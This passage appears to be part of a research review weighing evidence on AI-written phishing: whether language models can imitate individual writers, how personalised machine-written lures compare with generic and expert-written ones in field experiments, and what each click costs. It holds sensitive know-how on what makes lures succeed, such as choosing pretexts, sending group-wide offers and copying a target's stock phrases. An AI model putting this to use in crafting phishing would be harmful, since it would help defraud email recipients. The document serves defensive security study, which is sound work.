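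Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so the choice of model doesn't explain why one study's verifiers accepted nearly all the emails and the other's rejected most of them. Differences between the verifiers may explain some of the gap. The more likely reason is that a model can easily reproduce the topics a person writes about, but their style is much harder to imitate.

Some of Zeng and Nini's verifiers rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. This seems to be partly because people reuse their favourite words and constructions, and GPT-4o's text was more varied than the writing it was supposed to imitate.

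### Newer models and copied phrases

The newest test is in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* by Gupta and Ishihara (2026). For each of 100 reviewers, they gave six models, all available in January 2026, three of the person's Amazon reviews and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They counted an imitation as a success if an authorship program placed it close enough to the person's real reviews.

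Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was next at 2.5%, and three of the other four models never succeeded.

Gemini did so well largely because it copied the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found 743 sentences in its reviews that matched the samples exactly, and 690 even when they instructed it not to copy. They found 58 when they compared the reviewers' own reviews with one another. A Markov chain with a long context also copies. Most of the other models reused too few phrases, fewer than the reviewers themselves did, which fits Zeng and Nini's explanation.

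Copying is a poor way to learn a style, but it might work for an attacker who has broken into Tomas's mailbox. Tomas's usual greeting and a few of his stock phrases could be enough to imitate him in a short email.

Gupta and Ishihara chose the reviewers whose writing was most consistent, and consistent writers were the easiest to imitate, so the success rates would probably be lower for people in general. However, all the models worked from a few samples and simple instructions, and Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more elaborate attacks deceived authorship programs up to 78% of the time. Models released since January may also imitate writers better.

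A verifier is much harder to fool than a busy colleague because it measures every word, whereas Ines may click after reading two lines about a catalogue she is expecting. Gupta and Ishihara make the same point and cite studies in which human readers failed to notice imitations. But they didn't ask people to judge the texts, and neither did Zeng and Nini or Wang and colleagues. Baki and colleagues did, but their participants had only just encountered the writer's style.

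## Do personalised machine-written lures draw more clicks than generic ones?

Personalised machine-written lures probably do draw more clicks than generic ones, but the advantage looks closer to twofold than to the threefold or fivefold increases in the best-known results. In the largest test, a field experiment, Czybik and colleagues sent simulated phishing to the staff of TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany. They report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. But among people who could have received either kind of lure, the click rate for personalised lures was about 1.8 times the rate for generic ones, and some of that difference may be due to the choice of pretext.

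Few experiments have compared the two kinds of lure. SNAP_R's main test had no generic tweets, and Hazell never sent the emails to members of Parliament. Czybik and colleagues list three earlier field studies of machine-written phishing with more than 9,000 recipients each, but all three used fixed templates, so they can't show whether using a target's profile makes a lure work better.

### The Braunschweig experiment

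Czybik and colleagues published their experiment at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The participants were researchers, administrators, technical staff and working students. The team collected their addresses as an outsider would, mostly from staff directories and departmental websites.

The 3,731 people without public information could receive only generic lures. Half of them, chosen at random, received one that a person had written, and the other half received one that a language model had written. Most of the other 4,010 people received personalised lures, but the team randomly picked 600 of them to receive generic lures instead:

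| Lure | People with public information | People without |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, machine-written | 3,310 | 0 |
| Personalised, hand-written | 100 | 0 |
| Generic, machine-written | 300 | 1,865 |
| Generic, hand-written | 300 | 1,866 |

The hand-written generic lure was a password-reset message for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from a template the university had used in its phishing training. For the machine-written generic lure, GPT-4o wrote three candidates and the team picked one, an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication. Everyone in a generic group received the same text.

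Czybik and colleagues generated the personalised lures with small local models of between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They chose these models partly for privacy and partly because an attacker might want to avoid commercial services that could detect the activity. They acknowledge that online models are more capable. The leading models of December 2026 are far stronger than the ones they used.

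The machine-written generic lure had two advantages unrelated to personalisation. A stronger model wrote it, and people chose it from several drafts, whereas the team screened the personalised lures only to remove inappropriate ones. These advantages should have made the personalised lures look somewhat worse than they would have in a fair comparison.

### A warning and an open door

A week before the first lure went out, all participants received an email about the university's phishing training. It linked to advice on recognising phishing and told them to delete suspicious messages, but it didn't say when the simulated attacks would arrive. The university's administration and staff council required this warning. The lures followed over two weeks, during working hours.

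Czybik and colleagues argue that the warning lowered the click rates, and they cite another experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. That argument is convincing, but the warning's effect on the relative gap between personalised and generic lures is harder to predict. The warning would have widened the gap if it mainly reminded people what a fake password reset looks like, but narrowed it if it made them wary of unexpected invitations from strangers.

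The university also put the sending server on its spam filter's list of approved senders so that the filter wouldn't block the messages. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to lures that get through, but can't show how many of each kind would reach an inbox under normal conditions. In a separate check, the filter caught almost none of the messages.

Some messages still failed to arrive, probably because the addresses were out of date in many cases. The click rates below are shares of the messages delivered:

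| Lure | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, machine-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, machine-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, hand-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because they divided by the 3,310 messages sent, but used the number delivered for the other two. The slip makes personalisation look slightly less effective.

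Overall, they report that personalisation produced 2.74 times as many clicks as traditional methods. This is the 10.8% click rate for all the personalised lures divided by the 3.9% rate for all the generic ones. The personalised lures include 99 that a phishing researcher wrote by hand, which did much better than the model's. Without those 99, the ratio is 2.6, so including them changes it only slightly, and much less than the mix of recipients does.

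### Comparing similar people

Everyone who received a personalised lure had public information online, but 85% of those who received a generic lure had none. If people with public information are more likely to click on any email, the published comparison overstates the effect of personalisation.

Among recipients of generic lures, 5.9% of those with public information clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 80 experiments.

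One plausible reason is that people whose addresses appear on a website probably have more contact with strangers and may be used to opening their emails. Another is that the addresses without public information may include more old accounts that nobody reads. The delivery figures fit this second reason, since the generic lures reached 91% of the people with public information but only 83% of those without. An abandoned account can also still accept mail, which lowers the click rate.

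Czybik and colleagues foresaw this problem, which is why they sent generic lures to 600 people with public information. Their appendix gives the results for this group, although their main comparison doesn't use them. Among people with public information, chance alone decided who received which kind of lure, so this is the fairer comparison:

| Lure, people with public information only | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
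|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, machine-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, both kinds | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic, machine-written | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, hand-written | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |

The personalised lures drew 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones. If the two kinds worked equally well, a difference this large would occur in about one in a thousand experiments, so the advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 1.25 to 2.5 times. The published figure of 2.74 times is just outside that range.

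The comparison with the machine-written generic lure alone best fits the question, because a model wrote both messages. The ratio there is only 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 15 experiments, which misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance.

Little should depend on that threshold, though. The machine-written generic lure failed to reach 12% of these recipients, while the personalised lures failed to reach only 4%. Dividing clicks by messages sent instead of messages delivered gives click rates of 6.0% for the generic lure and 10.0% for the personalised ones, and the difference then passes the threshold easily. The data favour a modest advantage for personalisation, but its size is uncertain because the generic lure drew only 18 clicks. They give weaker support to the paper's statement that the near-tripling holds whether a person or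 a model wrote the generic lure.

An attacker who wrote to the whole university would get less than 1.8 times as many clicks by personalising lures, because nearly half the staff had no public information to use. Sending personalised lures to staff with public information and generic lures to the rest would give an overall click rate of about 7.1%, assuming that all the messages arrived. Sending everyone a generic lure would give about 4.8%. The attacker would therefore get about 50% more clicks than from the generic campaign, which would itself produce several hundred.

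The click rate for personalised lures also varied with how much public information there was about each person, and people with the longest profiles clicked least. The 1.8 figure is an average over people with very different amounts of information online.

### The pretexts differed too

Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable, but the lures differed in more than personalisation. The generic lures asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey, while many of the personalised ones offered something like a conference or a collaboration.

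The password reset was at a particular disadvantage because it closely resembled messages from two training campaigns in 2024, which 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff had clicked. Some employees had therefore seen a very similar message before, and may then have been shown a page saying they had failed a test. The survey was new, but few people are eager to answer questions about internal communication. An invitation to speak at a conference is more attractive to an academic.

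Each generic click rate also depends on a single text. A better survey email might have drawn 9% of recipients and a worse one 2%, and the experiment cannot show how typical the two generic emails were. The personalised rate is an average over more than 3,000 different emails. Identical emails are also easier to expose, because one suspicious employee can warn nearby colleagues who received the same message.

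One way to separate the effect of personalisation from that of the pretext would be to swap the lures, but Czybik and colleagues had no group that received swapped lures. In such a test, Ines, the botanist, would receive an invitation that the model had written for a mechanical engineer, and the engineer would receive hers. Only the match between lure and recipient would change, while the model, the invented senders and the general type of pretext would stay the same. If swapped lures drew nearly as many clicks as matched ones, the invitation pretext would account for most of the clicks.

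An attacker might not care about the distinction. One of the main uses of a profile is to choose a pretext that suits the recipient, and a model did this for each person in the experiment. A botanist who clicks because the invitation is about plants is responding to personalisation. But if any academic would have clicked on a standard conference invitation, the attacker could have got the same result without looking anyone up.

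The figure of 1.8 could also be too low for current systems. Many of the emails contained little from the profiles they were based on, so the experiment tested fairly weak personalisation, and a stronger model might make better use of the same information. How much this would change the figure is unknown, because a stronger model would also write better generic lures.

### The trial with 101 volunteers

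Heiding and colleagues found a much larger difference. In their trial, 54% of the people who received a fully automated personalised email clicked, compared with 12% of those who received the control message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the personalised emails.

The trial had 101 participants, whom the team assigned at random to four groups. The published percentages imply that 14 of 26 people clicked on the automated emails and 3 of 26 clicked on the control message:

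| Lure | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Control message | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the personalised emails almost certainly did better than the control. The ratio between them is about 4.7, but the trial is too small to measure it precisely, and the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 14. The Braunschweig figure of 1.8 falls inside that range, so the two experiments don't contradict each other, even though their headline results look very different.

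Heiding and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 100 to 125 participants, assuming a large effect. With groups of about 25, a trial can detect a jump from 12% to 54% but would usually miss a rise from 6% to 10%.

### What the control message was

A ratio of click rates also depends on the generic message used as the baseline. According to an earlier account of the trial by Heiding and colleagues, the team started with spam from their own inboxes. Many email programs blocked it, often because it contained text or links that people had already reported. The team then made the wording gradually less suspicious until all the programs they tested accepted it.

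The final version mentioned a research seminar, so it was slightly tailored to people at universities and, in that respect, a stronger control than ordinary mass phishing. But it was still toned-down spam, while the personalised emails came from a model the team had chosen for its credible and relevant writing and had instructed to use established persuasion techniques. The 42-point gap therefore reflects better prose and a more attractive offer as well as personal details.

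Another group in the trial helps to separate these. Its members received an email written by human experts that invited students from any field to apply for research positions. The text was essentially the same for the whole group, which makes it close to a generic lure by the definition used for Braunschweig, yet it also drew clicks from 54% of them.

An offer that suited the whole audience worked about as well as emails that drew on each person's projects and interests. This suggests that much of the gap between 12% and 54% came from offering students something they wanted, and less of it from individual details. The groups are too small to prove this, since a real difference of 20 points between the expert email and the automated ones could easily have gone unnoticed.

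The participants' own explanations, however, suggest that personalisation helped. When the team asked why they had trusted or distrusted the email, about 40% of the answers in the groups with machine-written emails mentioned personalisation as a reason for trust, while nobody in the control group mentioned it. But people aren't always right about why they clicked, and a recipient who finds personal details reassuring might also have clicked without them. The researchers also categorised the answers together, without checking whether they would have agreed independently.

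The team's previous trial, with 112 participants, shows how much a control group's click rate can vary between trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* reports that 19–28% of its control group clicked, compared with 30–44% of those sent GPT-4 emails. Czybik and colleagues classify that trial as generic phishing, while Heiding and colleagues place it at the middle level of personalisation. Either way, the GPT-4 emails were less tailored than those in the later trial.

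If 24% of the later trial's control group had clicked, a rate within the range for the control group in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, the same personalised emails would have looked 2.3 times as effective as the control emails instead of 4.7 times.

### Why 54% in one experiment and 10% in the other?

Heiding and colleagues' volunteers clicked on personalised lures at five times the rate of the Braunschweig staff. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the two groups also had very different expectations.

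Heiding and colleagues recruited participants with flyers around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering five dollars as a gift card or donation. People who signed up gave their affiliation and field. The team told them to expect targeted marketing emails based on this information, and didn't mention phishing or click tracking until the end. Participants at Braunschweig hadn't volunteered, and their most recent contact from the organisers had been a warning.

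Suppose Ines had volunteered, told the researchers that she was a botanist, and later received an email about a botany project. She might well have assumed it was one of the emails she had agreed to receive. She would have been less likely to assume this about a message that still read a bit like spam. The recruitment could therefore have raised the click rate for personalised emails more than the rate for the control, exaggerating both the rates and the ratio between them.

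The offer also suited the participants unusually well. Most were students or researchers, and one said they were already applying for programmes like the one in the email. A research opportunity would interest far fewer people in a company's accounts department.

The 54% could be too low, because some participants may never have seen the email. Heiding and colleagues report that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. They counted either clicking or claiming the gift card within a week as activity, and the group totals imply that 44 of the 60 active participants had clicked. Dividing the clicks by 60 would give a rate of 73%, which is too high because it leaves out people who read the email, ignored it and didn't claim the $5 gift card.

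The 54% figure is therefore a fair estimate for student volunteers who expect tailored email and have no reason to think about phishing. For the staff of an organisation with regular training, 10% is a much better starting point, although it comes from weaker models and people who had just received a warning.

### Tests at a bank and two other organisations

Other simulations have varied personalisation, mostly with weaker comparisons. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, describe one at an Israeli financial institution with nearly 5,000 employees. It ran from July 2021 to January 2022, and people wrote the lures. In each wave, the researchers randomly distributed different emails among the staff. They classed an email as personalised if it used the recipient's name and had a topic that matched employees' interests:

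| Wave | Pretext | Type | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Changes to parking | Personalised | 35% |
| July 2021 | Choosing a holiday gift | Personalised | 30% |
| July 2021 | Covid-19 advice | General | 10% |
| January 2022 | Renewing a Covid-19 pass | Personalised | 12% |
| January 2022 | Ice cream coupon | General | 5% |
| January 2022 | Free financial lectures | General | 5% |

The personalised emails drew about three times as many clicks as the general one in July, and two and a half times as many in January. These ratios are larger than the one at Braunschweig, although the emails contained almost nothing about the individual. Apart from the name, the same text would have suited thousands of people, because parking matters to every employee who parks at work, and the bank's staff received a real email about gifts before the holidays every year.

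Using the recipient's name probably had little effect. Hillman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of field experiments from 48 papers, in which emails that addressed the recipient by name had the same average click rate as general ones, 17%. They credit the name and the topic together for their own result, but the two always changed at the same time, so their data can't separate the effects. Given the meta-analysis, the topic is the more likely cause.

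The bank's results also show how quickly the baseline can shift. The personalised email in January did only slightly better than the general email in July. Training and repeated tests may have made employees more careful, or the January email may have been less tempting. Comparing lures from different months could therefore easily have shown no benefit from personalisation, or a much larger one.

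*Artificial Scams* (Maroni, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested an automated system that started with only an email address, searched social media and wrote a lure with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eight of the 28 students who received these lures clicked (29%), compared with one of the 27 who received a generic lure based on a real phishing email (4%).

The system is closer to current technology than the Braunschweig models, but its comparison of personalised and generic lures is much weaker. The students in the personalised group had volunteered through a form that their cybersecurity and machine learning lecturers had passed on, and many had supplied links to their social media profiles. The university's IT department provided the other group, engineering students from a wider range of courses, who received their email about three weeks later.

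Maroni argues that the volunteers' technical background and advance knowledge of the study probably made them more cautious, so the true effect would be larger. That may be right, but the volunteers, like Heiding and colleagues' participants, had agreed to take part in a study and may have been more willing to open a message that seemed connected with it. Also, only one person in the generic group clicked, and a second click would have cut the ratio from nearly eight to about four.

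In a thesis at Utrecht University, Brachten (2025) tested lures written by GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in a professional services organisation. The personalised lures led to significantly more clicks than generic ones, and more people completed the requested action. However, the generic figures came from earlier campaigns, so this comparison has the same weakness as one between July and January at the bank. The choice of model made no significant difference, which is a little surprising if better models should write much better lures.

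Brachten also compared two levels of personalisation within the new campaign, which avoids the problem with the old data. More people completed the action when lures used facts about the organisation than when they used facts about the individual. Brachten suggests that too much personal detail can make recipients suspicious.

This fits the results for the parking email at the bank and the experts' invitation to students. In all three cases, a message that suited a whole group did at least as well as individual tailoring might be expected to do. An attacker can find out where people work and what their colleagues usually receive without researching each person. For Ines, a believable message about the museum's new parking permits might work as well as one about ferns, and the attacker could send it to everyone else in the building.

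## Are they as effective as lures written by skilled people, and what do they cost?

An email written for a large group draws about the same number of clicks whether a skilled person or a good language model writes it. A person who researches each target and writes to them individually may still do better. At Braunschweig, such lures drew more than twice as many clicks as the machine's. But the machine's lures cost about three cents each, so paying a person makes sense only for unusually valuable targets.

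### A gap at Braunschweig and a tie among volunteers

Czybik and colleagues sent hand-written personalised lures to 100 randomly chosen people with public information, and 24 of the 99 who received one clicked. In the trial with 101 volunteers that Heiding and colleagues ran, the experts and the machine tied:

| Experiment | Skilled people | Machine | People's rate ÷ machine's rate | 95% confidence interval |
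|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig | 24 of 99 (24%) | 330 of 3,177 (10%) | 2.3 | 1.6–3.4 |
| Volunteers | 13 of 24 (54%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 1.0 | 0.6–1.7 |

The intervals barely overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A more likely reason is that the people in the two experiments did different jobs.

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the Braunschweig lures, spending five minutes reading web pages about each person and two minutes writing. The researcher had the same information as the models and used the same invented senders, so the topics were similar, and a more tempting pretext is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The difference probably lay in how the writer used the facts. The models' emails typically reused less than a fifth of each profile, whereas anyone who reads about Ines for five minutes can see that the email should mention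 the fern catalogue.

The experts in the other trial wrote one invitation for their whole group, so the tie doesn't show how the machine would compare with an expert who spent several minutes on each person.

Heiding and colleagues also used a stronger model and put a lot of work into refining its instructions, whereas Czybik and colleagues deliberately avoided such refinement. A stronger model would probably have narrowed the gap at Braunschweig.

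The volunteer trial also could not easily show whether one good lure was better than another, because about 40% of the participants showed no activity after signing up. If they never saw their email, no lure could have worked on much more than 60% of the group, and lures of quite different quality could all have had success rates in the mid-50s.

The experts' score is also uncertain because a formatting mistake in 11 of their 24 emails turned the rest of the message into one long link. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked (73%), compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%). Chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in eight, so the mistake may have made no difference. But without it, the experts' emails might well have had a lower click rate than the machine-written ones.

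A single researcher produced all the hand-written lures in the Braunschweig study, so the 24% reflects that person's skill. Another expert could have done noticeably better or worse.

### Expert rules against GPT-4 in 2023

A year earlier, in the same line of research, lures written by people had clearly outperformed machine-written ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* describes an experiment in which 112 participants each received one of four emails about a coffee-shop gift card. One was an existing phishing email, and GPT-4 wrote another. The researchers wrote the third by following the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible, relevant and consistent with what the recipient expects. For the fourth, they used the same rules to guide and improve GPT-4's work.

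The published click rates are ranges because many participants may not have been reading their email. Only 77 of the 112 answered the follow-up message and claimed their reward. The lower figure for each email counts everyone who was sent it. The higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered:

| Email | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19% | 28% |
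| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| People following the rules | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the rules | 43% | 81% |

The ranking depends on whether inactive participants are counted. Among all participants, the email written by people did much better than the combined one, but among active participants the two were level. Judging by the figures, nearly half of the group that received the combined email was inactive, compared with about one in eight of the group that received the email written by people. The rates among all participants are the fairer comparison, because the researchers assigned all 112 at random and because a click alone was enough to count someone as active.

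The comparison tested more than writing skill, because the people's email had a logo and named the university, while GPT-4's did not name it. The rates also include clicks after a second sending, since anyone who hadn't clicked after three days received the same email again.

IBM got a much closer result in an early test. It sent emails with a survey as the pretext to more than 800 employees of a global healthcare organisation, and the human-written version did slightly better than the machine-written one.

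Between the two trials, the rate for machine-written lures rose from 30% to 54%, while the rate for expert-written lures fell from 69% to 54%. More than a third of the narrowing therefore came from the experts doing worse. Heiding and colleagues treat the later tie as evidence of rapid progress by the machines, but the two trials also used different offers and different participants.

The researchers' ratings of the text are more direct but less objective evidence of progress. They would have left 71% of the model's emails unchanged in the later trial, compared with 25% in 2023. (The 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, so there may have been as few as four emails.) For another group in the later trial, two of the researchers checked each machine-written email before it went out. They changed the text of 48% of them, usually by only a word or two. Of the 25 recipients, 14 (56%) clicked,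 which is practically the same as the 54% for unchecked emails.

### One email for thousands of people

Much larger experiments have compared a person and a model writing a single text for many recipients. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* reports one on 9,129 employees of a large American public university, which lasted about 90 days. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organisation, usually from a colleague's hijacked account. GPT-4 and a communications professional received the same three briefs and wrote one email for each:

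| Pretext | Writer | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | Person | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a solar eclipse | Person | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| | GPT-4 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Person | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| All three | Person | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did clearly better only with the eclipse email. The researchers also mark the overall difference in clicks as significant, but chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in 15, which just misses the usual threshold. GPT-4's click rate was slightly higher, and the people who clicked on its emails were no less likely to enter data. About 44% did so with either writer's emails.

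The pretext affected clicks far more than the choice of writer did. The supervisor's request drew more than four times as many clicks as the job offer, whereas GPT-4's lures drew only about 11% more than the professional's overall.

The design probably made the two writers look more alike than they would be in practice. The researchers chose the pretexts, which may be where an experienced attacker contributes most. They then adjusted the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. This left only the prose to compare, with three examples from each writer, so GPT-4's win on the eclipse could be due to one good sentence.

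In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) compared machine-written lures with conventional ones and with emails that put the link in a QR code, testing them at three organisations. Czybik and colleagues, summarising the study, report 36,699 participants and click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and say that machine-written lures sometimes beat the conventional ones. However, the smallest company received only about 60 emails across the three types, so a 30% click rate for one type there would mean about six people. Like the university experiment, this one used fixed templates instead of individual lures.

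### A contest with professional attackers

The boldest claim that machines have overtaken people comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares its AI system with red teams, professionals who attack an organisation in order to test it. The click rates appear in Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025):

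| Date | AI | Red teams | AI compared with red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 9% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* describes this as a 55% improvement in the AI's performance, which is the 31% deficit plus the 24% lead. The AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, and the AI moved ahead because the red teams' rate fell by nearly half.

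Hoxhunt replies that the 2023 rates are a poor reference point because it was then using simple ChatGPT prompts and later switched to a more elaborate, multi-step system. That is reasonable, but it also undermines the 55% figure. The last two rows are more useful. Over those few months, the AI's rate rose by about a third while the red teams' rate hardly changed, which suggests real improvement. Even so, the AI leads by only about half a percentage point, and Hoxhunt, as a training company, has an obvious interest in reporting a lead.

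### Has the gap closed?

For a single text sent to many people, language models had probably caught up with skilled writers by 2024. GPT-4 could match a communications professional, and the leading models of December 2026 write far better than GPT-4.

The Braunschweig experiment is still the best evidence on lures that someone researches and writes individually, and in it the person's lures easily outperformed those of small, weak models. The leading models have probably closed much of that gap, because the small models' main fault was making poor use of the facts they had. But a better model doesn't always get more clicks, since GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version in Brachten's test.

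None of these comparisons with skilled writers used a model released after early 2025. A newer study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, reports that participants found machine-written lures more natural and less suspicious than real phishing emails. But real phishing is often crude, so it is much easier to improve on than an expert's work, and the participants rated the emails instead of receiving them in their inboxes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that individual machine-written lures are about as effective as those by skilled writers only as a reasonable guess.

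There is no good reason to think, as Czybik and colleagues do, that their hand-written 24% is an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. It reflects seven minutes of one researcher's time. A person could do better with more time, and a model can read many more pages in those seven minutes than a person can.

### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about 20 dollars on web searches and estimated that renting a graphics processor for 50.5 hours would cost another 100 dollars. They generated 4,010 emails, each of which cost three cents and took 45 seconds. The researcher who wrote emails by hand needed seven minutes for each, or nearly 12 hours for all 100.

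Heiding and colleagues estimate that their fully automated emails cost four cents each. Two team members also did the same work by hand for four targets. On average, they took 23 and a half minutes to collect as much information as the tool did, and ten more to write the email. The total of about 34 minutes is a rough average because it comes from only four targets. It is nearly five times the Braunschweig figure, mostly because the Braunschweig researcher worked to a strict time limit.

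Dividing the cost of a lure by its click rate gives the cost of a click. The result for hand-written lures depends heavily on what the writer's time is worth. Heiding and colleagues use two hourly wages, an American average of $34.55 and a global average of $2.25:

| Lure | Time or cost | Cost per click, US wage | Cost per click, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig, machine | 3 cents each | $0.30 | $0.30 |
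| Braunschweig, by hand | 7 minutes each | $17 | $1.10 |
| Volunteers, machine | 4 cents each | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Volunteers, by hand | 34 minutes each | $36 | $2.40 |
| Volunteers, one expert email | 30 minutes for 24 people | $1.30 | $0.09 |

The fourth row is hypothetical because Heiding and colleagues only timed that work. Its figures assume that 54% of recipients would have clicked on such emails too. The other rows use messages sent as the denominator, because an attacker pays for every message whether or not it arrives.

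In the Braunschweig study, a click from a hand-written lure cost more than 50 times as much as a click from a machine-written one if the human writer was paid the American wage, but less than four times as much at the global wage. In the 12 hours that the researcher took to get 24 clicks, one graphics processor could have written about 930 emails, which would have drawn more than 90 clicks at the same click rate.

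That advantage disappears if the attacker has only 100 people to write to. The machine would then get about 10 clicks and the researcher 24. The 14 extra clicks would cost about $400 in American wages, or $29 each. That is far too much to spend on an ordinary victim, but very little if one of the 100 can authorise payments for a large company.

The most automated option isn't always the cheapest. In the last row of the table, one expert email for a whole group cost only nine cents per click at the global wage, about the same as the machine's individual emails. It would cost less per click in a larger group, as long as the offer still suited everyone.

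### Does automation raise profits 50-fold?

Heiding and colleagues conclude that automation makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They multiply the click rate by the chance that a click leads to money and by the average amount gained from each success, then subtract the costs and divide by the time each email takes.

The largest profits in their published table assume that 7.9% of clicks pay off and that each success brings in $136. For an attacker on the global wage, the calculation runs as follows:

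| | Expert | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected takings per email | $5.82 | $5.79 |
| Cost per email, including time | $1.14 | $0.09 |
| Profit per email | $4.68 | $5.70 |
| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Profit per hour | $9.40 | $342 |

The machine's hourly profit is 36 times the expert's. The figure of 50 probably comes from the earlier account by Heiding and colleagues, which used a Russian wage. That account gave hourly profits of $338.60 for the machine and $6.10 for the expert, a ratio of about 55.

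Nearly all of the advantage comes from speed. Per email, the machine is only about 1.2 times as profitable as the expert, but it sends 30 times as many in an hour. The claim therefore depends on the expert spending half an hour per email, but the experts in the trial wrote one message for the whole group. If half an hour covers the message and sending takes no time, the expert's hourly profit overtakes the machine's once the group reaches 30 people. The 36-fold figure is much more plausible for lures that a person writes individually, which took the team 34 minutes each but were not sent to anyone in the trial.

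The chance that a click pays off is another weak point. Heiding and colleagues found no good estimate for phishing, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing. The 7.9% rate is for food and drink, the best-performing industry. At the median rate of 2.35%, the machine earns $98 an hour and the expert $1.20, so the ratio between them rises to about 80 even though both earn much less than at 7.9%. At the lowest rate, 0.6%, the expert loses money and the ratio is meaningless. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much more phishing to expect.

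The calculation also leaves out the work that follows a click, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone has to spend ten minutes on each click, trying a stolen password or answering a reply. This would hardly affect the expert, who gets about one click an hour. The machine's emails would bring in 32 clicks for every hour of sending, which would take more than five hours to follow up. The machine's advantage over the expert would fall from 36-fold to about sevenfold. An attacker who could automate the follow-up would keep more of the advantage.

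Finally, Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs $16,120. At the median rate of 2.35%, an attacker would have to write to 9,878 people to recover that cost, assuming that 54% of them click, as the volunteers did. If only 10% clicked, as at Braunschweig, the attacker would need about 66,000 targets, more than 16 times the number of staff for whom Czybik and colleagues found any public information.

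## Which personal details make a lure convincing, and which give it away?

A personal detail makes a lure more convincing if it fits the recipient's job and routine. A wrong or vague detail can expose the lure, as can a request that would normally arrive some other way. Adding more details does not help much. In a survey, people found lures only slightly more convincing when the generator had more information about them, and at Braunschweig the people with the longest profiles clicked least.

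### Adding workplace details

Francia and colleagues at Brigham Young University asked each of 180 participants for their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, plus a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o used these facts to write each person eight emails, two at each of four levels of personalisation, with each level adding details to those in the level before. An email to Ines, the botanist, would mention only the museum at the first level, but would include Tomas and the fern catalogue at the fourth.

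Participants scored each email from 0 to 100 for how convincing it was, and chose what they would do with it. The model failed to return four of the emails, which left 1,436 ratings:

| Level | Details added | Average score | Would click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

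Scores rose by an average of 2.40 points per level, which is small given that scores within a level typically differed from the average by about 30 points. Only the fourth level differed clearly from the first in how many people would click.

The odds that a participant would click rose by 28% per level. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so someone with a 30% chance of clicking has odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. A 28% increase brings the odds to 0.55, which is a probability of 35% (0.55 ÷ 1.55), or about five more clicks per hundred emails. Someone with a 5% chance of clicking would click on only about one more email per hundred.

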